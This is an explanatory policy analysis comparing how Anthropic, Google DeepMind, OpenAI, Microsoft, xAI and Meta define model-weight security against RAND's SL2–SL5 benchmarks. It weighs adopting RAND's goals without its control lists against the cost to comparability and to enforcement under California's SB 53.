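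Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* web page is more specific. In October 2024 it described 17 planned security controls for ASL-3, many of which Anthropic said were already in place. Access to model weights would be temporary and would require a justification, a colleague's approval and a physical security key. Employees' computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would plant fake model weights as bait, which nobody would have an innocent reason to access. It would also sweep its offices for listening devices.

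Anthropic's list includes a second person's approval and sweeps, which both have counterparts on RAND's SL3 list. But Anthropic called its list non-binding and did not compare it with RAND's.

Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy defined each ASL by a list of required controls. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the detailed ASL-3 requirements with overall standards so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. Google published its disclaimer about RAND's benchmarks about four months later.

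Anthropic did keep the standard as a condition. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it at once, version 2.2 allowed interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If those measures also failed, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the security was ready. Outsiders could know which attackers mattered and what would follow a failure, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard.

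### Version 3: SL4 for the industry

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, contrasts the new version with Anthropic's original commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

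These are the security parts of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons of known types | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
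| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research; comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI searches for threats | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the first row, Anthropic's plan is stricter than its recommendation, because ASL-3 covers organized criminals as well as opportunists. In the other two rows, the recommendation is much stricter than the plan, especially for insiders. Anthropic thinks a developer whose model automates research should be able to show that even its most privileged employees could not use or alter the model to cause a catastrophe. The 2025 ASL-3 standard did not cover anyone with access to the systems that process the weights.

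Anthropic writes that adequate protection "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4", but that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers or states inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so if the most capable states joined, the recommended level could fall even if the model stayed the same.

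SL4 could also turn out to be too low for models that can automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thief. Such a model is a plausible target for a leading state's top-priority operations, which SL4 is not meant to stop, so a developer could reach SL4 and still be unable to make that argument.

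Unlike Google, Anthropic does not say whether it means RAND's goal or RAND's list of measures. An appendix to version 3.4 suggests it means the goal. In it, Anthropic says that specific lists of controls for future capability levels had proved "overly rigid", and that it prefers to set out what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address. It still uses the term ASL for its current protections. If Anthropic does mean the goal, its position on RAND's levels is similar to Google's, except that meeting the recommended level is one of two ways for Google's own models to pass a test, and SL4 has no such role for Anthropic.

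### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, traces how the wording changed. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the November determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

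Under version 3.4, the policy then in force, a developer's models can meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise see, meaning two years' progress in one. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81 times.

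Anthropic relied on the expected doubling. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. There were signs well before November that the threshold was close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress was already running at 1.97 times the baseline, according to Zinner. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold by mid-July.

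The policy pairs this threshold with security at roughly SL4 for the industry as a whole. For Anthropic itself, it calls for the research projects and logging in the table above, along with alignment assessments, better in-house testing for jailbreaks and externally reviewed risk reports. None of these is a security level, so Anthropic could have been following its policy on 11 November even if a capable state could still steal its weights, unless one of its commitments that depend on competitors applied. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

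Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, was stricter on this point. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, for models able to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic didn't publish the details of that standard in version 2.2. The older threshold also concerned what a model could do, not what the company expected of its successors, so it isn't certain that the old rule would have applied in November 2026. But once a model reached the threshold, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to protect it against theft by states, while version 3.4 requires the company to carry out a set of projects.

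### What Anthropic says it has in place

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on the security of model weights. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes it. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic recommends that everyone reach the level of security needed against those attackers, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets it.

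The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on how much data can leave the network
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of the only programs allowed to run
- hardware security keys
- authorization of devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud data may be stored
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- division of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
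- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Several of Anthropic's ten controls, such as the hardware keys and the data limits, resemble entries in RAND's lists. This is not enough to establish whether Anthropic meets SL3, because much depends on how the controls are configured. Anthropic's description of its data limits would fit RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour, but it would also fit a limit a thousand times higher. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls.

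Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, also describes security measures the company is still building. Its main security goal is a "leveling up" across many areas by 1 July 2027. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements, and in October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying computing platform. It also aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025 also covers the protection of weights, according to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page.

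The research projects are the part of Anthropic's plan closest to the physical isolation on RAND's SL4 list. Anthropic's *Previous goals* page records that the company set out to learn what its daily work would look like under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the matching physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and started using them.

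In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would make it easier to catch an attacker who swapped in altered weights. Anthropic now signs all model outputs in its internal traffic, and the checks have found one rare, harmless fault.

These projects are real progress, but the timing has not gone as Anthropic expected. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold met in November 2026, before the target dates for the logging and the broad security improvements. The determination concerns future models, so Anthropic may still have some time before those models exist, but it has not said how much.

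### OpenAI: controls without a named attacker

OpenAI's approach is nearly the reverse of Google's. In the security section of its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI lists controls and cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2 but names no RAND level. ISO 27001 is an international standard that requires an organization to identify its information security risks, choose controls to treat them and keep reviewing both. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a service company's controls against set criteria.

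Both are useful evidence that a company runs its security in an orderly way, but neither corresponds to a tier of attacker. A payroll company and a frontier AI developer can each hold an ISO 27001 certificate, although the AI developer has far more to fear from a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI's framework gives some information about how the company protects its weights, but readers have to guess which attackers those protections would stop. Google's framework identifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop, but leaves readers to guess what the protections are.

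The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links security controls to model capabilities. It distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open up new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if a model reaches Critical. The security controls for High capability include access management, layered defences, supplier security and independent audits. As in Anthropic's 2025 policy, security is a condition of releasing or further developing a model, but OpenAI defines that condition by the controls and its own judgement that they are sufficient. It doesn't list which attackers are in and out of scope, which would let someone test that judgement.

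### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Microsoft describes its attackers in words very like RAND's but doesn't cite a RAND level. For a model with a high-risk capability, it promises security against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is almost RAND's definition of SL3. Its examples of controls include encrypted weights, access limited mainly to core research and security teams, and tests in which specialists try to steal the weights. For critical-risk models, it expects to need physical limits on bandwidth and tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. RAND lists the bandwidth limits at SL4, and Google listed the workstations in 2024 but later dropped them.

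xAI states its goal in a single sentence. It says it has implemented security standards sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is a claim to have met a goal, where Google only recommends one. It is also hard to place on RAND's scale, because a lone hobbyist and a ransomware syndicate are both motivated non-state actors, and RAND puts them two tiers apart. xAI does not say whether its own employees count.

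Meta does not name attackers. For a model it rates as high risk, it limits access to a core research team and adds protections against hacking and exfiltration. For one it rates as critical, it stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts, with protections "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". RAND's levels and Anthropic's 2025 list both start from the attacker, so a defence too weak to stop that attacker is inadequate even if a better one would be expensive. Meta's wording allows it to leave out a control because of cost, and there is no stated attacker against which to judge the remaining controls.

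## The case for adopting the goal and leaving the controls open

A developer that adopts RAND's goals without its lists of security measures commits to a result. It says, for example, that its weights should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and its security team works out how. If the team finds a better defence next year, it can switch without waiting for a policy change. The public needs the weights to stay secure, but a company could implement every measure on a list and still have them stolen.

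### What RAND's disclaimer permits

Much in RAND's 2024 report supports this view. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", a phrase Google quotes to defend its own approach. RAND offers the benchmarks as a starting point for companies to adapt, and says that recommendations have to fit each system's circumstances. It also accepts that the best setup for an organization may differ from the benchmark, and that an organization may achieve similar goals "in a slightly different way".

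Some entries on the lists also allow equivalents. For SL3, RAND wants the measures in NIST SP 800-171 (the US requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information) or an equivalent. For SL4, it wants controls on a par with FedRAMP High, a tier of the US government's security program for cloud services, but doesn't insist on the certificate.

RAND limits this permission in the same passages, though. A company can use a list to find out whether its security "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" for a level or achieves a similar goal in a "slightly different way." To tell which, a security team has to compare its own controls with the list and explain the gaps.

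For example, SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy of the weights. A company might skip this step because it has already dealt with the same danger by keeping its weights in hardware that cannot output them. It might also skip the step because approvals slow its researchers down, which would leave a gap in its security.

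RAND therefore allows a company to adapt the list but not to ignore it. A company that lacks one of the listed controls may still meet SL3. But RAND estimated that the list is the minimum for that level, so a company that has never compared its own controls with the list can't cite RAND to support a claim that it operates at SL3.

### Disagreement among the experts

RAND's experts began to disagree over details at SL3, and their disagreement deepened at SL4 and SL5. This gives a developer some reason not to commit to one version of a list of controls.

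One dispute was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 list allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a server that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

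RAND notes that more restrictive interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity. A developer could use this to argue against a fixed cap on how many people have access. The weights may be safer when 150 researchers can reach them only through a narrow interface than when 40 researchers can read the file.

The experts also argued heatedly about limits on how much data may leave a system that holds the weights. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND included them in its SL3 and SL4 lists despite this disagreement.

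RAND's example figures for SL3 can conflict, which is one reason a team might not want to copy them into a policy. RAND suggests keeping total output below, say, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. A single researcher could then take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than the whole allowance, and 50 could take out 600, so the team would have to decide which figure to change.

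However, none of this shows that a developer's own choice would be better than RAND's compromise. The experts who wanted access for only a few dozen people would presumably find a cap of 100 too loose. RAND also found more agreement on which measures belong on each list than on which matter most, so a developer that drops a measure can't be confident it was minor. And the mismatch in the quotas is easy to find and correct because RAND published its figures.

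The argument from disagreement is also weak at SL2, where the experts largely agreed. Google bases its Security Level 2+ on SL2 but sets aside the SL2 list along with the others, so it would need a different reason to reject that list.

### Techniques that change

Google expects the measures needed for each level to change substantially, and RAND likewise expected its lists to need corrections over time. Confidential computing, the in-chip protection that Google planned for its TPUs in 2024, is an example. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. But in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on GPUs, the processors that run many AI models, and the existing GPU versions did not protect against physical attacks. RAND put it on the SL4 list with the qualification "when available", so a developer that copied the list into its policy would have to specify who decides when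 the technology is available.

Output limits could become obsolete because they work only while models are large. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing a one-terabyte model would take centuries, but stealing a 10-gigabyte model would take less than three years. Limiting output to 1 percent of the smaller model's weights per year would allow its researchers only about 11 kilobytes an hour in total. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A developer could then still comply with a 400-kilobyte limit, but a commitment to the goal would require it to find another defence.

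RAND warns most clearly about change in the category it calls AI model resilience, which covers defenses such as detecting malicious inputs or adding secret text before each user's prompt. It describes these defenses as new, fast-evolving and less reliable than most of the others. But only two of the roughly 40 entries on the SL3 list belong to this category. Many of the rest, such as background checks, guarded data centers and two-person approval of sensitive code, are unlikely to go out of date as quickly.

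A developer can publish a dated list of measures and revise even the entries that change quickly. Google issued four versions of its framework in less than two years, so it could have updated such a list at the same pace.

### Companies with their own chips and data centers

RAND wrote its lists for AI developers in general, and some entries fit a company like Google poorly. At SL3, RAND tells developers that use a cloud provider to choose a network reserved for sensitive data. At SL4, it suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation it wants, but a company that owns its data centers can design the isolation itself.

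Custom chips offer a similar advantage. RAND's SL4 list includes auditing the source code of all hardware, and RAND names GPUs and network cards as particularly large gaps. A developer that designs its own AI chips can inspect them far more easily than a customer can inspect another company's. It is also better placed to build the hardware modules that RAND wants for SL5.

The staffing entries seem to assume a smaller company. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organization's headcount, whichever is larger. For any company with more than 2,000 employees, that is more than the 100 or so people listed at SL4. A company with 100,000 employees would need a security team of 5,000 to meet the SL3 entry, even if only a few hundred of its staff worked anywhere near the weights.

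RAND advises small and medium-sized organizations to rely on large, trusted security platforms, and says that extremely well-resourced ones are more likely to benefit from tailored solutions. Google's position is close to this advice. Google DeepMind says that it protects its models with Google's common security infrastructure and Secure AI Framework, a company-wide approach with several layers of defence.

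But RAND advises adding tailored solutions to existing infrastructure, and it warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in defenses against another. A well-designed chip can protect the weights while a model is running, so Google's hardware could justify departures from the entries on storage and computing. It has little bearing on the entries about staff, such as screening the engineers who design the chips.

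Only a few companies can make this argument, too. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider is much closer to the organizations for which RAND wrote the entries on cloud storage.

### Secrecy

An attacker who knows exactly which controls a company uses can prepare for them. RAND accepts that AI developers have security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. Its SL4 list requires developers to treat the details of important parts of their weight security as sensitive, to discuss them only in secure places, and to have monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A company that published a full description of its SL4 controls would therefore violate that list.

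This is a good reason to withhold technical details but a weak reason to reject the benchmarks. A company can implement a list without publishing how it did so. RAND's lists have also been public since 2024, so a company that said it used the SL3 list as its starting point would tell an attacker little. Any exceptions would be sensitive because they could point to weak spots, but the company could keep those confidential.

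Some disclosure can even improve security. The SL3 list includes telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because that may deter a thief. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* listed some security measures in general terms for each of its levels, so Google evidently thought it could disclose that much safely.

### Checklists

A security team that has to complete a list of security measures may work through the list instead of addressing its worst problem. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's specific needs, though it also sees risks in overly flexible frameworks.

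RAND's SL3 list, for example, includes honeypots, which are traps such as the fake weights that Anthropic planned to plant as bait. RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. If a regulator or a company's board treated the list as compulsory, the security team would have to set them up even if it thought the money would do more good elsewhere. A team that only had to meet a goal could spend the money on the weakness it considered most serious.

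Much of RAND's SL3 list cannot be met by ticking boxes. The list calls for an elite outside team, with substantial funding and access to the design and code, to attack the company's systems. The team also gets employee credentials so it can test what an insider could do. At SL4, another team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get data out. These tests can reveal a weakness that the rest of the list misses.

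Lists also help with things that people forget. RAND says the most important concern at SL2 is to leave no blind spots, and gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has a less secure copy of the weights somewhere. A team focused on what it believes is its worst problem could easily overlook that copy. The SL2 list requires the company to either prevent such copies or search for them regularly.

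### What RAND wrote in 2026

RAND's July 2026 report on protecting AI know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is good evidence of how RAND now regards its lists, because the lead author of the 2024 report co-wrote it. RAND describes the new framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive", but this doesn't support leaving the controls open, because the condition concerns something else.

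RAND presents its framework as a guide to the security an organization would probably need if it wants, or is expected, to protect a particular insight against a particular class of attacker. RAND leaves the organization to decide which insights to protect and against whom. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. RAND then describes what the chosen level is likely to require. It defines each level as a set of measures sufficient against attackers of the matching tier, and again calls the listed measures the estimated minimum.

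The measures are as concrete as those of 2024. At level 3, researchers may not use their own devices for AI research. At level 4, security staff plant false information to help trace leaks, and the company restricts international travel. Level 5 includes on-site living quarters.

Few developers would want to treat a list that includes living quarters as compulsory, and RAND tells readers not to use its lists as a compliance checklist. It says many of the measures overlap or can partly replace one another. For temporary administrator rights, it accepts any technical controls that achieve the same outcome as a dedicated system. These points support a developer that wants to substitute its own controls. But RAND also repeats, almost word for word, its test of whether an organization consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level.

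The experts behind the 2026 report also disagreed, partly along professional lines. Some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and rooms shielded against electronic emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

The experts also argued about measures that would slow research down, mainly over whether the protection justified the slowdown. They generally did not dispute that the measures were needed for security or that they would slow research. A company that finds the slowdown too great therefore has a reason to aim for a lower security level, but not to claim the higher one without these measures or equivalent ones.

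In its framework, Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability and leaves the measures open, but Google DeepMind can accept security below the recommended level for its own models. That discretion weakens the case for open controls, which depends on the security team having a fixed goal to meet. For example, if other developers protected comparable models only at SL2, Google could decide that SL2 was adequate for a model for which it recommends level 3.

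## The case that a level without its measures cannot be compared or enforced

RAND wrote its security levels to give developers, governments and others a shared understanding of how a company's security measures "translate into actual security", an aim it repeated in its 2026 report on AI know-how. It accepted that developers have to plan their own defences. But it thought that if the theft of a model could harm the public, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could have consequences far beyond the company.

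A security level serves this aim by connecting a set of measures to an outcome. RAND says the levels indicate only what outcome a given set of measures is likely to achieve, not what outcome a model requires. If a developer adopts the goals and drops the measures, outsiders learn only which attackers it wants to stop. Some safety frameworks already included this information in 2023, before RAND published its final report.

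### RAND's warning about flexible frameworks

General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels in recent years. The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, guides each organization to define its own requirements. RAND acknowledged that this lets organizations fit their security to their needs. But it warned that without some other way to calibrate threats, measures and expected results, organizations "can reach wildly different conceptions of what is needed" to stop the same attackers.

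RAND considered such differences reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, where an organization is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. A furniture maker that underestimates industrial spies loses its own designs, but an AI developer that makes the same mistake may let someone steal a dangerous model and use it against others.

Standards for a narrower kind of system can be more concrete, because the systems have more in common. RAND's examples include FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, and SLSA, the software supply-chain standard that Google cited in 2024. RAND placed its own benchmarks closer to these than to the NIST framework, but did not make them compulsory. It worried that if a standard was too flexible, a company could follow all the instructions and still have an insecure system.

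When Google listed SLSA Build L3 in version 1.0 of its framework, a reader could look up what that level required, and a company that rejected those requirements could not claim the level. But a company can set aside all the measures RAND lists for SL3 and still use the name.

### What "likely thwart" leaves open

RAND specifies the staff, time and budget of each tier of attacker, but its goals are much less exact. RAND does not say what percentage counts as "likely", how long a system has to hold out, or against how many attempts.

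Two companies can both honestly say that they meet SL3 while accepting very different risks, depending on how they interpret "likely." Suppose one takes it to mean better than even odds against a single operation, so it could accept a 49 percent chance that a criminal syndicate succeeds. The other wants a 95 percent chance of getting through a year without a theft when ten syndicates try. If the attempts are independent, each can have only about a 0.5 percent chance of success. The first company therefore tolerates nearly a hundred times as much risk from each operation, and ten attempts against it would almost certainly end in a theft.

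RAND mentioned the problem of repeated attempts when it explained its experts' scores, but did not address it in the definitions of the levels.

Companies can also disagree about what they are protecting. RAND considered five environments when it wrote the benchmarks: training, research on large trained models, the developer's internal use, public access through an API, and copies that another organization runs on its own premises. A company might judge itself against SL3 and look only at the servers behind its public product, even though a copy stolen from the research cluster would be just as useful to a thief.

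Teams may also use different reasoning to decide whether they have met the goal. According to RAND, one common method is to estimate what an attack would cost, for example $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code remotely. RAND warns that this method misleads when the attacker is a state, which develops such tools once and uses them many times. One team might conclude that its system meets the SL4 goal because a thief would need $15 million worth of software flaws, more than the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. Another team might conclude that the same system falls short because OC4 attackers start with vast infrastructure and may already have the flaws.

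A developer that overestimates its security may see no sign of a theft and take this as evidence that it was right. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

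RAND's lists don't supply the missing probabilities either, because they rest on expert judgement. But two companies that use the same list can compare their security entry by entry, even if neither can quantify its risk.

### Three routes to the weights

RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Software attacks, physical break-ins and bribery can each be an independent path to the weights, and an attacker needs only one to work. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, where a fix had been available for more than two years.

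Take an invented developer with three routes to its weights. Over some period, attackers have a 5 percent chance of succeeding through its software, a 5 percent chance through a supplier and a 60 percent chance by bribing an employee. The chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40, or about 36 percent, so the developer has about a 64 percent chance of losing its weights. Two companies start from this position and spend the same amount on improvements:

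| | Software | Supplier | Bribery | Chance of at least one theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | 5% | 5% | 60% | 64% |
| Company A strengthens software and supplier security | 1% | 1% | 60% | 61% |
| Company B strengthens its defences against bribery | 5% | 5% | 30% | 37% |

Company A has cut two of its risks by four-fifths, which would look impressive in a security report, but its overall risk has barely changed. Company B is much safer, though it has only halved one risk. At the starting position, cutting the bribery risk by one percentage point lowers the total by about 0.9 points, while cutting either of the other risks by one point lowers it by about 0.4.

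The comparison holds even if the routes are not fully independent, since a bribed employee might also help with a software attack. The chance that at least one route succeeds is always at least the largest single chance and at most the sum of all three. That puts Company A between 60 and 62 percent and Company B between 30 and 40 percent.

Both companies could claim to meet the SL3 goal. Company A would be wrong, since its weights are more likely than not to be stolen, but it might not know. If its security team consists mostly of software specialists who put the bribery risk at 10 percent, they will calculate a total risk of about 12 percent. Such an error is plausible, because RAND's experts gave widely varying answers about human intelligence attacks, the category that includes bribery, and their combined score for bribery at OC3 was 4 out of 5.

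An outsider with the SL3 list could ask Company A about its insider-threat program and its limits on who can copy the weights. Weak answers would reveal the gap, though not its size. This doesn't always work, because a company can run background checks on everyone and still hire people who take bribes. But the outsider would at least know what to ask, whereas the claim "we aim to stop OC3" doesn't distinguish the two companies.

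### How Google and Anthropic rely on comparisons

Some of the developers' own rules require them to compare their security with that of others. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company accept security below a recommended level for one of its models on certain grounds, one of which is that the measures in place "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". Google also says it may adjust a recommended level if a model adds little to what less secure public models can already do.

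This fits Google's view that security levels work only if the whole field applies them. But to apply the rule, Google has to know how secure the other models are. The wording refers to security that another developer has "applied", meaning defences that exist, and a published goal is weak evidence of those. If Google matched Company A because both claimed SL3, it could end up accepting a 61 percent risk of theft.

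Google also doesn't say whether it would compare its security with that of the most secure similar model, a typical one or the least secure. If other developers adopted the same rule, two companies could each justify their security by pointing to the other, and both could fall below the level that Google recommends. A shared list of security measures wouldn't prevent this, but it would make the decline easier for outsiders to see. They could notice, for instance, that neither company still required two people to approve access to the weights.

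Google may know more about its competitors than the public does. It says it may draw on information shared through industry forums when it reviews its framework. This could make Google's comparison more accurate, but outsiders couldn't check it.

Anthropic relies on comparisons more formally. In Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, it makes three commitments that depend on other developers. A "highly capable" model in the table is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

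| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then commits to do |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and no competitor will soon follow | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have a highly capable model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
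| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

These commitments could soon matter, since Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026 based on the models it expects to build. The commitment for a company in the lead depends mainly on what competitors' models can do. The other two depend on competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

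Suppose three competitors have highly capable models. Two publish detailed accounts of their security, while the third says only that it meets the SL4 goal. Because the third company's claim is vague, Anthropic would have little basis for saying that all three can make a strong argument about theft, so its promise to match them or delay until it did would not apply.

A claimed level is even less useful for the commitment about better safeguards. Anthropic would have to learn of a particular measure, compare it with its own and estimate the cost of adopting it. It could begin that process if a competitor said its weights sit behind a hardware limit on outgoing data, but not if the competitor claimed only "SL3".

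Anthropic acknowledges that its flexible approach creates a challenge, because one developer's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's". RAND feared something similar. Anthropic proposes that third parties judge whether each developer's argument is good enough, ideally under government rules and in the meantime through auditors or standards bodies. These third parties could compare developers that use different controls, but they would need to see the controls and have a consistent idea of what counts as enough.

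### What would break the promise in California

A vague level can also make a law harder to enforce. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

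The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". California leaves developers to write their own frameworks, so the legal force of a security promise depends largely on how they word it. GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law and others, so wording that developers first adopted voluntarily can become the basis of a legal duty.

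Google explains in a footnote to version 3.1 that its numbered levels mean controls "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL N" and do not refer to RAND's benchmarks. The framework that a developer publishes under the California law may be separate from its safety policy, as Anthropic's compliance framework is. Suppose a developer promised in the framework covered by the law that its security would be generally aligned with RAND SL2. What would the Attorney General have to prove to show that the developer had broken its promise?

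A missing control might not be enough to show that a developer fell short of the level it claimed. RAND's SL2 list requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops. If investigators found the weights on a dozen researchers' laptops, the developer could reply that it never adopted the list and that it had encrypted the laptops.

A theft would not settle whether a system met SL2 either. The SL2 goal covers only "most" of the operations in its tier, so a system can meet it and still lose its weights to one of them. The Attorney General would also have to establish how capable the thieves were. If they belonged to a criminal syndicate, they were in a higher tier, and the SL2 goal does not include stopping them.

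The Attorney General's best option might be to call expert witnesses. Courts regularly use experts to apply standards as loose as "reasonable care", and RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs at SL2. A developer that lacked most of the SL2 measures and had no comparable ones would struggle to find a credible witness to say that it was "generally aligned". The promise is therefore enforceable against gross failures. Enforcement would be harder at SL3, and harder still at SL4, because the experts disagreed more about the higher levels.

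The Attorney General would face another obstacle if the framework also copied Google's discretion to accept lower security. A developer with that discretion could comply without reaching the level, as long as it made the judgement its framework calls for. Proving that a developer never made that judgement would be easier than proving that it judged badly.

The law also bans false or misleading statements, but the California Legislature exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Company A sincerely believes its risk is 12 percent, so its claim to meet SL3 might well be exempt. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of models used internally, so developers only send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

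This gives developers a reason to be vague. If a company promises two-person approval for every copy of its weights, it breaks that promise the first time someone copies them alone. If it only promises to align with a goal, its security can be far weaker before anyone can show a violation. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, especially if the company's security team already wanted to keep its options open. The fine is small for a large AI company, but Steptoe also mentions the loss of users' goodwill, which could cost more.

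### What the names of the attackers still convey

Supporters of open controls can reply that a shared vocabulary for attackers is useful even if it doesn't settle every comparison. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes RAND's report as very influential on companies' policies. Painter, METR's policy director, says published frameworks have become almost a standard for "directly comparing" the safety and security plans of otherwise very different companies.

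Published goals do make some comparisons possible. A developer that aims for SL4 has a harder task than one that aims for SL2, whatever controls they choose. A level also shows which attackers a developer does not aim to stop, so readers could object when Google recommended only SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons.

Painter also reports that such commitments lead companies to hire more security staff, because leaders realize that weak security could one day delay their models. A goal can have that effect even if outsiders can't verify it.

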